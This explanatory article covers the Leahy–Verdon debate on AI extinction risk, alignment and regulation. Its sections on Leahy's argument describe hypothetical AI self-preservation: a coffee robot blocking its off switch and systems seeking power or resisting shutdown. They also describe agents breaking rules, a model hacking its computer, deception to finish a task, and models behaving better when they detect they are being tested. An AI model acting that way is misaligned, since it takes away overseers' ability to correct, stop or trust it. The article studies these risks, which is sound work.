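# Connor Leahy and Guillaume Verdon on extinction risk from AI and the difficulty of alignment

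## The debate, its two speakers and the terms they used

On 3 February 2024 the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk published a debate between Connor Leahy and Guillaume Verdon about technology, values and the danger that advanced artificial intelligence might pose to humanity. Leahy, who then ran the AI safety company Conjecture, holds that people are likely to lose control of advanced AI and may die out as a result. Verdon, a physicist known to most of his followers as Beff Jezos, co-founded effective accelerationism, a movement that favours the fastest possible growth of technology and energy use. He holds that adaptation and competition offer better protection than restriction.

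The dispute between their camps had become public the previous year. In March 2023 Leahy signed an open letter asking AI laboratories for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest language model. In May he joined hundreds of researchers and company heads in signing a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Effective accelerationism gained its following over the same months, partly in reaction. Supporters, among them the investor Marc Andreessen, put the abbreviation "e/acc" in their social media profiles and called their opponents "doomers" or "decels", short for decelerationists. The first label appears in the title of the episode, Machine Learning Street Talk's *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer* (2024).

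Tim Scarfe runs the podcast, Machine Learning Street Talk, which lists Keith Duggar as a regular guest. The audio file lasts three hours and 18 seconds, including a few minutes of silence that Scarfe left at the end by accident and apologised for. The debate itself starts three and a half minutes in and runs for about two hours and 38 minutes before the closing chapter. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who published long timed notes on the episode, reported that the moderator almost never intervened, but did it well when he did. The speakers therefore chose the subjects themselves and could stay on one for as long as either wanted. Both said afterwards that the discussion had been good.

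A second episode followed on 21 April 2024. Machine Learning Street Talk's *Connor Leahy* (2024) collects about 80 minutes of footage and interviews from the day of the debate, including a conversation with Leahy's colleague Daniel Clothiaux and, in the last 23 minutes, interviews with the two debaters. The topics range from the nature of agency to the kind of institutions that could handle a dangerous technology. The hosts say in a disclaimer that they endorse neither man and "consider both of these views to be quite extreme". This is a fair warning to newcomers, since plenty of people who worry about AI are less pessimistic than Leahy, and plenty who want faster progress would not accept Verdon's philosophy.

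### The speakers

Leahy came to AI safety by building large models. In 2019, as a student working from his dormitory room, he built a system for training a model similar to OpenAI's GPT-2, the full version of which OpenAI was then withholding. The following year he co-founded EleutherAI, a group of volunteers who set out to replicate the larger GPT-3 and give the result away. Their GPT-J was the largest open-source model of that type when it was released in June 2021. In March 2022 he co-founded Conjecture to work on alignment, and he led it until 2026. That year he announced that the project was coming to an end and became US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns to prevent extinction from superintelligent AI. In the debate, Leahy, who had once circulated AI models freely, argues against the free circulation of dangerous designs.

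Verdon trained in mathematics and physics in Canada and worked on quantum machine learning at Google X, the company's laboratory for speculative projects. In 2022 he co-founded Extropic to build AI chips that use the physics of heat and randomness. That May, he and three other pseudonymous authors published the newsletter to which observers usually trace effective accelerationism. *Forbes* revealed in December 2023, with the help of a forensic voice comparison, that Verdon ran the Jezos account. When he debated Leahy, he had been defending the movement under his own name for about two months.

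His background in physics helps explain why a debate on AI policy turns so often to entropy. In a Twitter audio discussion from early 2023, transcribed in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), he said that mathematicians and physicists can talk themselves into nihilism, because if the universe ends in heat death, a final state in which nothing more can happen, then perhaps nothing has a point. He said he escaped this nihilism by coming to understand the forces that had produced life, intelligence and humanity, and where they were heading.

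Mowshowitz, who has criticised Verdon harshly, found him far more reasonable in the debate than on social media, where he posts as Jezos, and complained that he became combative again as soon as the debate was over. Jezos's posts are therefore poor evidence of what Verdon argued against Leahy, even when they cover the same subject.

### The terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. Such a loss could leave survivors, as under a worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow. A war that killed a tenth of humanity would not meet the definition if the survivors could rebuild.

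Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. Leahy's stock example, which he gave in the Open Source Initiative's podcast interview *Episode 3*, is a robot whose owner tells it to get coffee. The instruction is clear enough, but a human helper would also fill in the "hidden assumptions" behind it. The robot's only aim is coffee, so it goes through the wall, runs over the cat and throws grandma out of the way.

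A second problem in the same example arises when the owner rushes over to switch the robot off and the robot stops him. Leahy insists that this requires no consciousness or will to live. A robot that is off cannot fetch coffee, so a robot that pursues only coffee will resist the off switch. Loss of control is this situation on the scale of a society, where people can no longer correct, stop or replace the AI systems that shape events. A government would have lost control if it had put its power grid and its army under AI systems and then found that they ignored its orders. A single disobedient robot does not qualify, because somebody can still cut the power to the house.

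These three ideas overlap less neatly than they sometimes seem to in the debate. Alignment can fail without loss of control. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in February 2023, it was plainly not doing what Microsoft intended, but Microsoft dealt with this by limiting the length of conversations. Loss of control could also happen without killing anyone, though it would still count as an existential catastrophe if it were permanent and left people with no say over anything important.

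Effective accelerationism takes its name from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good, and whose members often rank extinction from AI among the most pressing problems. Accelerationists instead want civilisation to climb the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by the energy they command, and they measure progress by free energy, the energy available to do work. A typical supporter would oppose requiring companies to get a government licence to train large AI models, and would expect many AI systems competing in a market to turn out safer than a few under official supervision. Verdon says such rules destroy variance, the spread of different things that people are trying. "By killing variance, you're killing exploration", he said on Manifold, the podcast of the physicist Steve Hsu.

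A crux is a question whose answer would change a debater's conclusion. Leahy and Verdon both expect AI to become very powerful, so that is not a crux between them. Whether competing AI systems would hold one another in check seems a much better candidate. People who are confident that they would have little reason to ask for limits on development, while those who are confident of the opposite have little reason to trust the market.

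### Two ways for AI to cause extinction

The debate moves back and forth between two ways AI might cause extinction, misalignment and misuse. A misaligned system might cause extinction even though everyone involved meant well, because it pursued a goal its makers didn't want and they noticed too late to stop it. People might also cause extinction by misusing AI, for instance by having it design a pathogen. In that case the system does just what its user asks, and the fault lies with the user.

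These risks call for different remedies. Better alignment would help with accidents of the first kind, but alone it would do nothing against a murderous user and might even help him, since an obedient tool is more useful to him than an erratic one. Spreading AI widely may reduce or increase the danger from misuse, depending on the offence–defence balance, which is whether the technology makes attacking or defending easier. If defending is easier, a world in which everyone has strong AI could be fairly safe from any one attacker. But that assumes the defenders' systems do what the defenders want. If nobody knows how to align such systems, handing out more of them increases the number that could go wrong.

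Verdon's own fears also fall partly under misuse. Machine Learning Street Talk says he emphasises the dangers of over-legislation and centralised control. A small group that held the only powerful AI and used it to rule permanently would be misusing a system that worked properly. Under the definition above, that would also be an existential catastrophe, so Leahy and Verdon can both claim to be guarding against one.

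### Where the time went

Surprisingly little of the debate is about AI, given its reputation. Two chapters in the podcast's chapter list cover it: "AI discussion", from 1:02:29 to 1:07:38, and "Existential Risks and Future Planning", from 2:32:50 to 2:41:46. Together they last 14 minutes, or about nine per cent of the argument. The rest divides by subject as follows.

| Subject | Podcast chapters | Minutes |
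|---|---|---|
| Institutions and regulation | "Institutions/regulation"; "Competition vs. Regulation Dilemma" | 42 |
| Values | "Optimizing for growth vs value"; "Is vs ought"; "Morality / value" | 38 |
| Bans on technology | "Should any tech be banned?"; "Leaded Gasoline" | 24 |
| War and weapons | "War / global competition"; "Open source F16 designs"; "Offense vs defense" | 21 |
| AI and existential risk | "AI discussion"; "Existential Risks and Future Planning" | 14 |
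| Imagined catastrophes and attitudes to risk | "False vacuum collapse method?"; "What if there are dangerous aliens?"; "Risk tolerances" | 10 |
| Leahy's proposals | "What would Conor do" | 7 |

Machine Learning Street Talk's time codes for the video are five minutes and nine seconds later throughout than those for the podcast, so anyone checking a passage needs to know which version they have. For example, "AI discussion" begins at 1:07:38 in the video, which is when the chapter of that name ends in the podcast.

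Chapter titles are only a rough guide to what was discussed. An argument about leaded petrol or the plans for a fighter jet can also be an argument about AI, because someone who agrees that a government was right to ban one harmful technology accepts that bans are sometimes right, and the dispute becomes whether AI is a similar case. The forty-two minutes on institutions also bear directly on whether any government could regulate AI competently. But these analogies fit misuse much better than misalignment, since neither a fighter jet nor leaded petrol has aims of its own or resists the people using it. No chapter title mentions alignment or control, and the technical question of how hard it is to make a capable system do what people intend took up only a small share of the afternoon's debate.

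Mowshowitz observed that the first two hours of the debate dissected Verdon's positions far more than Leahy's. The chapter on what Leahy would do starts 100 minutes in. Verdon complained afterwards that Leahy had been grandstanding. Mowshowitz, whose views on AI risk are closer to Leahy's, conceded that some of the questions resembled traps, but he thought the focus on Verdon was right because Leahy's position was already well known and Leahy did set it out later.

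That may have suited an audience that had followed both men for a year, but it leaves a newcomer with a lopsided record, in which Verdon defends his premises at length and Leahy mostly tests them. Leahy's reasoning from capable AI to human extinction has to come largely from the interviews from the day of the debate, earlier appearances such as the one with the coffee robot, and later ones. His central claim has stayed much the same. In a 2026 interview, Modern CTO's *Confronting Plummeting Birth Rates & Banning Superintelligence with Connor Leahy*, he said that companies were building systems they expected to become more capable than humans, "and yet we don't know how to control them", and that the result could be human replacement or extinction. Such statements are good evidence of what Leahy believes, but they don't show that Verdon had heard the argument in that form, and it would be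 unfair to count Verdon's silence on a point against him if Leahy never raised it in the debate.

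## Leahy's argument that people would lose control of advanced AI

Leahy thinks people would lose control of advanced AI by default, without anyone intending it. His argument, pieced together from the debate and his other statements, has five premises.

1. Companies will build AI systems more capable than people.
2. Training will give those systems aims that nobody chose and nobody can check.
3. Almost any aim gives a capable system a reason to gain power and to stop people switching it off.
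4. Nobody knows how to correct a system that can outthink its makers.
5. The first serious failure may be final, so people can't count on learning from it.

If all five hold, people lose control, and extinction or replacement by machines may follow. The argument depends on all five. For example, a system with bad aims does limited harm if people can correct it in time, and one with good aims may do no harm even if nobody can correct it.

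### What Leahy said, and where

According to *My thoughts on the Beff Jezos Connor Leahy debate*, a viewer's running notes posted on the forum LessWrong, only the premise about final failure came up directly in the debate, after about two hours and 40 minutes. Leahy said that if people keep rolling dice at random, with no plan to stop or to remove the bad faces, "eventually you roll death". He said he was not claiming to know which technology would go wrong or when. A commenter replied that Leahy had been making this point for hours through his analogies.

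If each roll of Leahy's dice, meaning each new system, carried a 1 per cent risk of ending humanity, the chance of surviving a hundred rolls would be 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. After three hundred it would be about 5 per cent. But disaster is bound to come eventually only if the risk per roll doesn't fall too quickly. If it started at 1 per cent and halved with each new system, the total risk over an endless series would stay below 2 per cent. Leahy allows for this when he talks of removing the bad faces from the dice, so his main disagreement with Verdon is over whether ordinary development removes them quickly enough.

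They then argued about timing. By the viewer's account, Verdon agreed that people should work on policy and institutions but thought it was far too early. Leahy asked when the right time would be, got no answer beyond "not now", and shouted that Verdon had no plan. The viewer sided with Verdon, writing that people could keep reassessing and slow down if, say, an AI trained to collect diamonds in the game Minecraft instead hacked the computer it was running on. The commenter replied that if astronomers gave a comet a 10 per cent chance of hitting Earth in a hundred years, it would be absurd to wait until it was close.

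The comet analogy is a good answer to the view that a distant danger needs no preparation. It is a weaker answer to the viewer's position that AI will improve gradually and give plenty of warning. The viewer complained that Leahy had assumed the opposite without arguing for it, and judging by the notes, that seems fair.

Leahy defended the other premises elsewhere. In the Open Source Initiative interview, from about 2022, he pointed to programs that had learned within two or three years to produce photorealistic images and solve hard mathematical problems. He asked listeners to imagine progress continuing at that pace for two more years, and then for another two. He argued that either progress would slow for some reason or very powerful systems would arrive soon. This is only an extrapolation, but Verdon doesn't contest it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On the debate between Jezos and Leahy*, found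 both men's models of the world remarkably similar to his own, but with differences that change the key decisions.

The premise about aims starts from reinforcement learning, in which developers write a function that scores a system's behaviour and training strengthens whatever raises the score. The score stands in for what the developers want, and a capable system may find ways to raise it that they would hate. Leahy imagined a company telling a system far smarter than any human to maximise the company's share price. The system could do this by hacking the stock exchange or by blackmail. He added that developers can't find such a flaw by reading the code, or repair it in the model once they have seen it.

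He was more hopeful about this then than his later statements suggest. He described how a team had edited a GPT model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. He rejected the idea that neural networks are impenetrable black boxes, and expected researchers to understand them far better "very soon". This premise therefore describes the present state of knowledge, and research could overturn it. In his 2026 interview with Modern CTO, he still treated the problem of control as unsolved.

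Leahy's clearest statement on power-seeking comes from a 2023 debate with the programmer George Hotz, which Tim Scarfe also moderated. He said he expected a very large share of the goals a system might have, and of the ways it might pursue them, to involve increasing its own options. Money, computing power and spare copies of itself are useful for almost any project. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, because systems with different final aims converge on the same means. He also said that controlling such systems was very hard. He thought a group of able people might solve the problem in about ten years, but he said they had a deadline.

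### The coffee robot

Leahy uses the example of a robot that is sent for coffee and stops its owner from reaching the off switch to illustrate why an ordinary goal is enough to make an AI resist being turned off. Let *c* be the robot's chance of delivering the coffee if nobody interferes, and *q* the chance that the owner gets to the switch. The robot succeeds with probability (1 − *q*)*c* if it ignores the switch and *c* if it blocks the owner, so blocking the owner improves its chance of success whenever *q* is above zero.

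The obvious fix is to give the robot a reward, *r*, for being off, where delivering coffee is worth 1. If *r* is smaller than *c*, the robot still does better by blocking the owner. If *r* is larger, it does best by switching itself off at once, without delivering any coffee. Leahy described both failures in the same interview, saying that robots either resist or "become suicidal". The robot has no incentive either way only if *r* exactly equals *c*, and *c* changes whenever the beans run low or somebody closes a door. Leahy called this the stop button problem. He said that nobody knew how to solve it mathematically, and guessed that about 200 people worldwide were working on it.

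The example shows that resistance to shutdown can follow from a harmless request. It assumes that the robot cares only about its one aim, understands what the switch does, and is strong enough to keep its owner away from the switch. It also assumes that the robot chooses actions purely by their effect on the result. A system trained to imitate considerate people might stop when asked because that is what such people do. The example doesn't illustrate aims that nobody chose, since the owner asked for coffee.

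Leahy described the technical problem partly as building a system that understands that "get the coffee" also means "don't run over grandma". That part of his argument is dated, because today's language models understand this. It is still an open question whether a system that understands an unspoken condition will also act on it.

### Verdon's objections

Verdon answered arguments of this kind more fully in June 2026, when he spoke to Steve Hsu for Manifold at a conference in Berkeley. He did not make these points to Leahy in 2024, and the replies below are from what Leahy had said to other people.

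He first disputed the premise about power-seeking. He said current systems have little or no interest in their own survival because they are stateless, meaning that they keep nothing between sessions except some notes. "They do a bit of work and then they get shut down," he said. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that chatbots secretly fear death. But an example Leahy gave years earlier, of a robot fetching coffee, in effect replies to it. The robot needs to pursue its goal only until the coffee arrives, and an AI agent could likewise pursue a task within a single session. The notes could also carry an aim from one session to the next.

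Verdon concedes that machines with lasting memories might come to want to survive. In that case, he says, people who talk of unplugging them or bombing data centres would be provoking a war. But he hopes that everyone will own a personal AI that keeps learning as they use it. His reassurance depends on AI being stateless, as current systems are, so it would not apply to the personal AI he hopes for.

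He also accuses pessimists of projecting human motives onto machines, as if they were "self-interested, greedy humans" who had evolved to protect themselves from others. Hotz had made nearly the same objection in 2023, saying that people want power because of evolutionary pressures that AI does not share. Leahy answered Hotz with his argument about options, saying that power is useful whatever a system's goals are, so a system could seek it without having evolved to desire it. When Hotz said that he sought power himself and people kept blocking him, Leahy replied that someone a hundred times smarter would probably succeed.

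Leahy's answer is incomplete, because counting all possible aims reveals little about which ones training produces. Developers test their systems and discard some of the bad ones, so the aims aren't random. Leahy therefore needs his other premise, that nobody can check what aims a system has ended up with. But Verdon's own view makes it hard for him to raise this objection. In the same interview he says that every system tries to maximise its persistence and grows more intelligent in order to do so. If that law covers AI, machines will seek to persist for reasons of physics, and nobody has to project anything onto them to expect this. He could say that the law applies only to things shaped by selection, but companies and customers select among AI systems too.

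Verdon said pessimists had expected a human-level AI to improve itself "overnight" because they did not understand optimisation or the thermodynamic limits on computation. Any computer needs energy and gives off heat, so a program can't become arbitrarily powerful just by rewriting itself. He also expects progress to level off for a while because people can build only so many nuclear reactors to power AI chips.

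Verdon's own figures suggest that these limits leave a great deal of room for AI to improve. He put the human brain at 20 watts and guessed that Anthropic's Mythos model needed something like a megawatt, which is 50,000 times as much. He also spoke of getting 10,000 times more intelligence per watt from the hardware he is developing. Physics may well rule out an overnight leap, but if these figures are right, it doesn't rule out systems far beyond human ability. Leahy's argument requires such systems but not an overnight leap, although a slower rise would give people more time to notice failures and respond.

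Leahy has also described a faster route that wouldn't have to wait for new reactors. He told Hotz that someone might discover algorithms so much better than existing ones that human-level AI could run on hardware like a mobile phone's. He could imagine this happening but didn't predict it, and it is hard to see what evidence could settle the matter before someone found such an algorithm.

Verdon's last objection is that dwelling on doom helps to bring it about. He calls this hyperstition, meaning a belief that makes itself true. He says people steer the world towards what they expect, as a driver steers towards whatever he is looking at. People who obsess over dangerous viruses study how to make them, and then one leaks. He says the heads of AI companies learned from warnings about human-level AI how valuable it would be, and that the warnings helped them recruit talented people who feared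 it. His interviewer, John Greer, remarked that some people at the conference said much the same of themselves and regretted having helped to advance the technology.

Leahy accepts some of this. He told the Open Source Initiative that publishing the GPT-3 paper had done 99 per cent of that model's damage, because it showed others what was possible, and he admitted that some of his own group's work might have had bad effects. In the interview with Modern CTO, while discussing falling birth rates, he said that American psychiatrists had campaigned in South Korea in the 1980s and 1990s to warn people about anorexia, which was almost unknown there. Hospitals, he said, then began to see patients with it. He was not answering Verdon, but the story supports Verdon's general point that a warning can spread the thing it warns against.

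Even so, the hyperstition argument doesn't contradict any of Leahy's premises. It concerns the effects of arguing for them. If fear can bring about an AI catastrophe, one must be possible. Verdon would need to show that worry does more harm than the precautions it leads to would do good. He gives anecdotes about the harm but doesn't estimate how much good the precautions would do.

### What tests of current systems could show

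Researchers can test part of this dispute on AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. They can give an agent a task, restrict how it may do it, and count how often it stops at the restriction and how often it looks for a way around it. If agents often broke rules that their developers wanted them to follow, that would lend some support to Leahy's premise about aims, though a habit of breaking rules is weaker evidence than a settled aim would be.

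If the rate of cheating on test tasks fell sharply from one model to the next, Verdon would have some support, since that would suggest that ordinary development does remove bad faces from the dice. Even at a low rate of one run in a thousand, an agent that ran a million times would still break the rules about a thousand times. Such a figure doesn't belong in Leahy's dice argument, however, because cheating on a test task is very different from ending humanity.

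A closer parallel to the coffee robot would be a model that deceived someone to finish its task, even though it classed the same deception as harmful when researchers asked about it separately. Such deception would require neither a will to survive nor human greed. The case would also show that a system can understand an unspoken condition and still break it, so better understanding alone does not solve the problem.

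The viewer who wanted to wait for a warning gave the example of the Minecraft system that hacks its own computer. By his standard, such an incident would be a reason to slow down. But it wouldn't show that control of a far more capable system would fail, as long as the developers could still cut off the system's internet access or shut it down. Leahy's fourth premise concerns systems that could stop developers from doing either.

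Tests of weaker systems may not settle that question, even if the results keep improving. The improvement may come from better training, or from models behaving better when they can detect that they are being tested. A system more capable than its testers would presumably be even better at distinguishing a test from real use.

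## Verdon's argument that adaptation and competition are the better protection

Verdon thinks the world changes too fast for any central authority to plan its safety. He argues that people protect themselves by trying many approaches at once, because some will suit whatever comes next and competition will remove the ones that fail. He thinks the gravest danger from AI is a large gap in power between whoever has the best systems and everyone else, so he wants to spread capable AI widely. He says central control attracts people who want power for themselves and gives an attacker a single point to capture. He also says that enforcing a worldwide halt to AI development would require a tyranny.

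Verdon defended the outline of this argument in the 2024 debate with Leahy. According to Machine Learning Street Talk, he stressed growth and adaptability, and both men discussed how to keep power in balance. Most of the detail comes from his June 2026 interview with Manifold for the documentary *Machine God*. His hosts mostly agreed with him, so he could explain his argument at length but met little resistance. He said he used to favour "pure decentralization" and now thinks some central control is necessary, though he still opposes regulating AI for now.

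### Variance and Fisher's theorem

Verdon borrows a distinction from computer science between exploration, or trying new things, and exploitation, or making the most of what already works. A company that only exploits can look stable for years until a rival finds something better. He gives his own chip company as an example of exploration. It may fail, but he says somebody has to try the idea because nobody knows what is coming.

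To support this he mentions theorems by the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher, without stating one. The relevant result is Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, from 1930, which says that selection raises a population's mean fitness at a rate set by the variance in fitness. In a simple version, type *i* makes up a share *pᵢ* of the population and grows at rate *fᵢ*, and *m* is the average growth rate. Types that grow faster than average gain share, at the rate *pᵢ*(*fᵢ* − *m*). The average therefore rises at the rate

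Σ *pᵢ*(*fᵢ* − *m*)²,

which is the variance of the growth rates.

Suppose half of an industry grows at 2 per cent a year and half at 4 per cent. The average is 3 per cent, and at first it rises by 0.01 percentage points a year. If the two rates are 0 and 6 per cent, the average is still 3 per cent, but it rises nine times as fast. The average rises because the faster-growing firms come to make up more of the industry, even if no firm improves. Selection also reduces the variation in growth rates as the slow firms dwindle, so Verdon is right that a population has to keep exploring to keep improving this way.

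But the theorem assumes that there is a surviving population for selection to act on. When one firm fails, others can take its place. If everyone shares a single fate, there is only one thing to select, so the variance is zero and selection improves nothing. Verdon comes close to conceding this when he explains why governments adapt more slowly than companies. He says that selection can't easily remove bad governments, and that exposing whole countries to it would devastate the people who live there. Exposing all of humanity to it would surely be worse.

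### The same gamble for a thousand firms and for one civilisation

Suppose a player stakes everything, twenty times in a row, on a gamble that triples the stake with probability 0.9 and destroys it with probability 0.1. The chance of surviving is 0.9^20, or about 12 per cent. If 1,000 firms play separately, about 122 of them survive, each with 3.5 billion times what it started with, and anyone who had invested a little in every firm would make a huge profit. A single civilisation playing the same game has the same 12 per cent chance of surviving, but if it loses, nobody is left to learn from the mistake.

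A player who looks only at average returns will miss this danger and never stop, because each round multiplies the expected stake by 2.7. An investor who stakes only 85 per cent of his money each time never goes broke, and typically about doubles it every round. Verdon compares pessimists to people who keep their savings out of the market and never see them grow, but people who do invest rarely stake everything on one bet. Humanity's equivalent of the money held back would be a group of people whom the disaster couldn't reach. Verdon hopes for a settlement on Mars, which might protect people from an asteroid but perhaps not from a hostile AI.

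Many of the risks from AI resemble the thousand firms. If a company hands its accounts to an AI agent and goes bankrupt, its competitors can learn from that and carry on. A worldwide loss of control of AI, or the release of a pathogen designed with AI, would be much more like the single civilisation.

Other risks fall in between. If a thousand companies all built their products on the same model, one flaw could affect all of them at once. This is a problem for Verdon's recommendation of open-source AI as a way to spread power. Publishing a powerful model lets many more people use it, but they all get the same model, so it may add very little variance.

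Even genuine variety helps less if one competitor's failure can kill bystanders. About 878 of the thousand firms fail in the example. If each failure had a one in a thousand chance of killing everybody, the chance of surviving all 878 would be about 42 per cent. Adding more firms would lower it further. Nobody knows the chance that a single AI failure would kill everybody, but Verdon's argument holds only if it is extremely low.

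In the interview, Hsu raised a milder version of the problem, suggesting that pessimists would accept as much variance as they could get as long as the risk of things going very badly wrong for humans was as low as possible. Verdon replied that "you can't make that trade", because cutting off extreme outcomes also cuts off the unexpected discoveries that drive progress. He thinks this leaves a rigid system that breaks when the world changes.

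That is true of some rules but not all. A licensing system strict enough to stop a dangerous model would probably stop some very useful ones too. But bankruptcy law encourages people to start riskier businesses by limiting what they lose if the business fails.

Verdon's better reply is that standing still is also risky. He imagines two Earths, one that accelerates and one under central control, and an asteroid that wipes out the second because its people never developed the means to protect themselves. If stagnation carried a 1 per cent risk of extinction per round, a civilisation that chose it would have an 82 per cent chance of surviving twenty rounds. That is far better than 12 per cent, but stagnation would be the worse choice if developing AI carried the smaller risk. Asteroids are a weak reason to hurry, because impacts on that scale are so rare that a few decades of delay would add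 little risk.

### The danger of a wide gap

Verdon's main fear is that anyone with far more capable AI than everyone else could predict how other people think and so control them. In the worst future he describes, a world government takes over the leading laboratories and persuades people that they aren't responsible enough to have AI. It then uses its own system to manufacture their consent to anything. That system would be a singleton, an AI system or organisation so powerful that nothing else can check it. He said he would rather die than let this happen.

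Verdon doesn't think good intentions are much protection. He calls Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, a good person, but says concentrated power is "a magnet for power-seeking parasites" who could take over the company. He argues that whoever corrupts the centre of a centralised system controls all of it, whereas if power is spread among many groups, the others can outgrow one that is corrupted.

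This is a good argument against giving any single body permanent control of AI, and people who want more caution than Verdon does also take it seriously. One of them is Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, who has debated Verdon. His alternative, "d/acc", calls for accelerating more carefully to avoid both concentrated power and loss of control, according to a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*, Zvi Mowshowitz weighs the risks of one dominant AI against those of many, and discusses the need to pace development at the frontier.

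Competition may also fail to keep power spread out. Verdon says that companies grow smarter to secure resources, then use those resources to get better at securing more. This can let the leading company pull further ahead. Governments use antitrust law to prevent this in other industries, but antitrust law is a limit that a central authority places on competition.

Evidence from 2026 gives Verdon reason to worry about his own remedy. In June he said that Anthropic's trouble at the time with the US government would not have arisen if OpenAI and xAI had also had models comparable to Anthropic's Mythos. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are some months behind the leading public ones, and the leading laboratories have stronger models they haven't released.

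A lead of a few months matters more when progress is fast. If the pace of progress doubled, a six-month lead would contain as much progress as a one-year lead did before. And if the leaders keep their best research tools in-house, publishing older models won't close the gap.

### Fighter jets, defence and limits on competition

The debate moved from global competition and war to whether designs for the F-16 fighter jet should be open source, and then to offence and defence. Leahy had told George Hotz in their 2023 debate that openly sharing dangerous AI knowledge helps bad actors. The F-16 example is difficult for Verdon's argument because hardly anyone would want every militia to have fighter jets, even though this would narrow the gap in power.

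The comparison makes open AI look safer than it is in one respect, because somebody with the plans for an F-16 still needs a factory, fuel and a trained pilot, while somebody who downloads a model needs only computers to run it. But it is also unfair to AI, which has many peaceful uses. Verdon made a similar complaint in 2026 about comparisons with nuclear weapons, which he called totally destructive, whereas he said intelligence "creates more order rather than chaos".

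Verdon accepts that people can use AI to attack others, and he proposes giving the defenders better AI. He describes a continuing game of cat and mouse in which AI strengthens computer networks and protects people from biological threats. Whether this works depends on the balance between offence and defence, which may differ between fields. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers within hours, but a vaccine takes months to test and manufacture while the virus keeps spreading.

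Even if both sides had equally good AI, defenders would have a harder task because they also have more to protect. If a country has 1,000 hospitals and each has an independent 99.9 per cent chance of being secure against a particular attack, the chance that all of them are secure is only 37 per cent.

War between states is another problem for an argument that relies on selection. Verdon fears that if each government merges with its AI laboratories, every major country will have its own singleton, and rivalry between the singletons could cause large wars. He thinks many smaller systems would have no incentive to clash on that scale. But states fought one another long before AI, and losing a war can destroy a good society along with its mistakes.

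Leahy argued in the debate that society has to set bounds on competition. Companies compete on price and quality partly because the police would stop them from burning down each other's factories. Verdon's argument also depends on such bounds, since he praises markets for turning self-interest into "emergent altruism", and markets need enforceable property rights and contracts. After the debate Verdon, posting as Jezos, treated Leahy's remark about enforcing these bounds as a call for violence. Mowshowitz thinks the remark was a tactical mistake but rejects that reading. He says Leahy was describing the state's monopoly on force, which lets people settle disputes without violence, and wasn't threatening anyone or urging anyone to act.

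Leahy has since given an example of competition producing something he thinks nobody chose. He told Modern CTO that dating apps have so changed social norms that many young people now find it inappropriate to approach someone in a bar, even though "no one even likes" the apps. He also said that almost none of the apps make a profit, but Tinder's owner has made money for years. Tinder's profitability arguably helps his case, because it shows that an app can survive by making money even if its users wish that everyone would stop using it. Surviving competition therefore doesn't show that something is good for people.

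### What each man would do

Verdon wants everyone to own a personal AI, and he asks people who worry about the future to contribute to open-source projects or join smaller laboratories. He would extend the American right to free speech to "synthetic speech" and add a right to own computing power for AI, modelled on the right to bear arms. He says the gap between citizens and governments should be smaller, though not everybody needs a supercomputer in the basement.

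Verdon opposes detailed regulation. He argues that very little information reaches the people at the top, so they should exert only a little control. His model is the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, which makes one broad choice and leaves the rest to companies. He allows that AI might need some regulation eventually, but he thinks every current proposal has the wrong scope, and he would not regulate AI until people understand how it works.

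Leahy told Hotz in 2023 that he would limit computing power as a precaution until people understood the risks better, and that he believed countries could coordinate to prevent misuse. At ControlAI he now argues for banning superintelligence outright. He also objects to how much companies decide without democratic oversight, a problem he says is most acute in AI. Verdon has similar complaints about unaccountable power, but Leahy wants the law to restrain it, while Verdon relies mostly on competitors.

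A cap on computing power seems to satisfy Verdon's test for good regulation, because it is a single number, much like an interest rate, that officials could set without managing anyone's research in detail. His argument about information therefore doesn't apply to a cap, and he has to rely on his other objection, that nobody could enforce one without tyranny.

The objection that a pause would be hard to enforce is stronger. In the interview, Verdon said the authorities would have to watch "every ounce of compute" and every person in a basement, and ban whole branches of knowledge. Hsu added that if Singapore stayed out of an agreement and kept building, it would win. Verdon expects that even if the United States and China agreed to pause, both would keep building in secret because the rewards are so great.

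For now, enforcement wouldn't require searching basements. Training the most capable models takes huge data centres, which are hard to hide, and Verdon himself expects the supply of nuclear reactors to hold AI back for a while. But enforcement would get harder as chips and algorithms improved, and Verdon's company is trying to make AI hardware vastly more efficient. This is a problem for Leahy, who thinks human-level AI might one day run on hardware like a mobile phone's. If so, inspecting data centres wouldn't be enough, and a lasting ban might require the kind of surveillance that Verdon fears.

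### The American restriction of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government used export controls to restrict Claude Fable, one of Anthropic's most capable models. Verdon said this showed that concentration had backfired on the people who wanted it. He said Anthropic had lost control of its own model, because the government had used it for warfare against the company's wishes and other customers could no longer use it.

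Liron Shapira, who hosts the YouTube channel *Doom Debates* and wants AI development to stop, drew a different lesson. In *Why I'm Happy the US Government BANNED Claude Fable*, he called the action a "clown show" with bad motives but welcomed it as proof that a government can pause AI. He said officials kept changing their reasons. They cited a dangerous jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards), which Anthropic said was nothing special. They also complained that Amodei had been unresponsive, which the company denied.

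Shapira is right that a government can act quickly against one company's model. But this falls short of a worldwide pause, and he acknowledged that the action took no account of China or a treaty. The action also did not hold Anthropic back for long, since it had released a newer version, Claude Fable 5.2, by November.

Verdon's explanation is also incomplete. If three companies had had equally capable models, the government might have been less interested in Anthropic's, but it could have used the same powers against all three. Prakash Narayanan, who was interviewing Shapira and is more optimistic about AI, called the action "a small tyranny" and worried that such selective treatment would make technology companies mistrust the government. This criticism supports Verdon's fear of central power better than his own account of the episode does. The government would have found it much harder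 to restrict a model that people had already downloaded, which gives Verdon a reason to favour open models and Leahy a reason to want limits before anyone releases them.

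## The thought experiments and the search for the root of the disagreement

Leahy first pressed Verdon on whether society should ever ban a technology. According to *My thoughts on the Beff Jezos Connor Leahy debate*, Verdon avoided the question for some time, then conceded that some technologies might deserve a ban. The exchange lasted fifteen and a half minutes, based on the chapter times from Machine Learning Street Talk.

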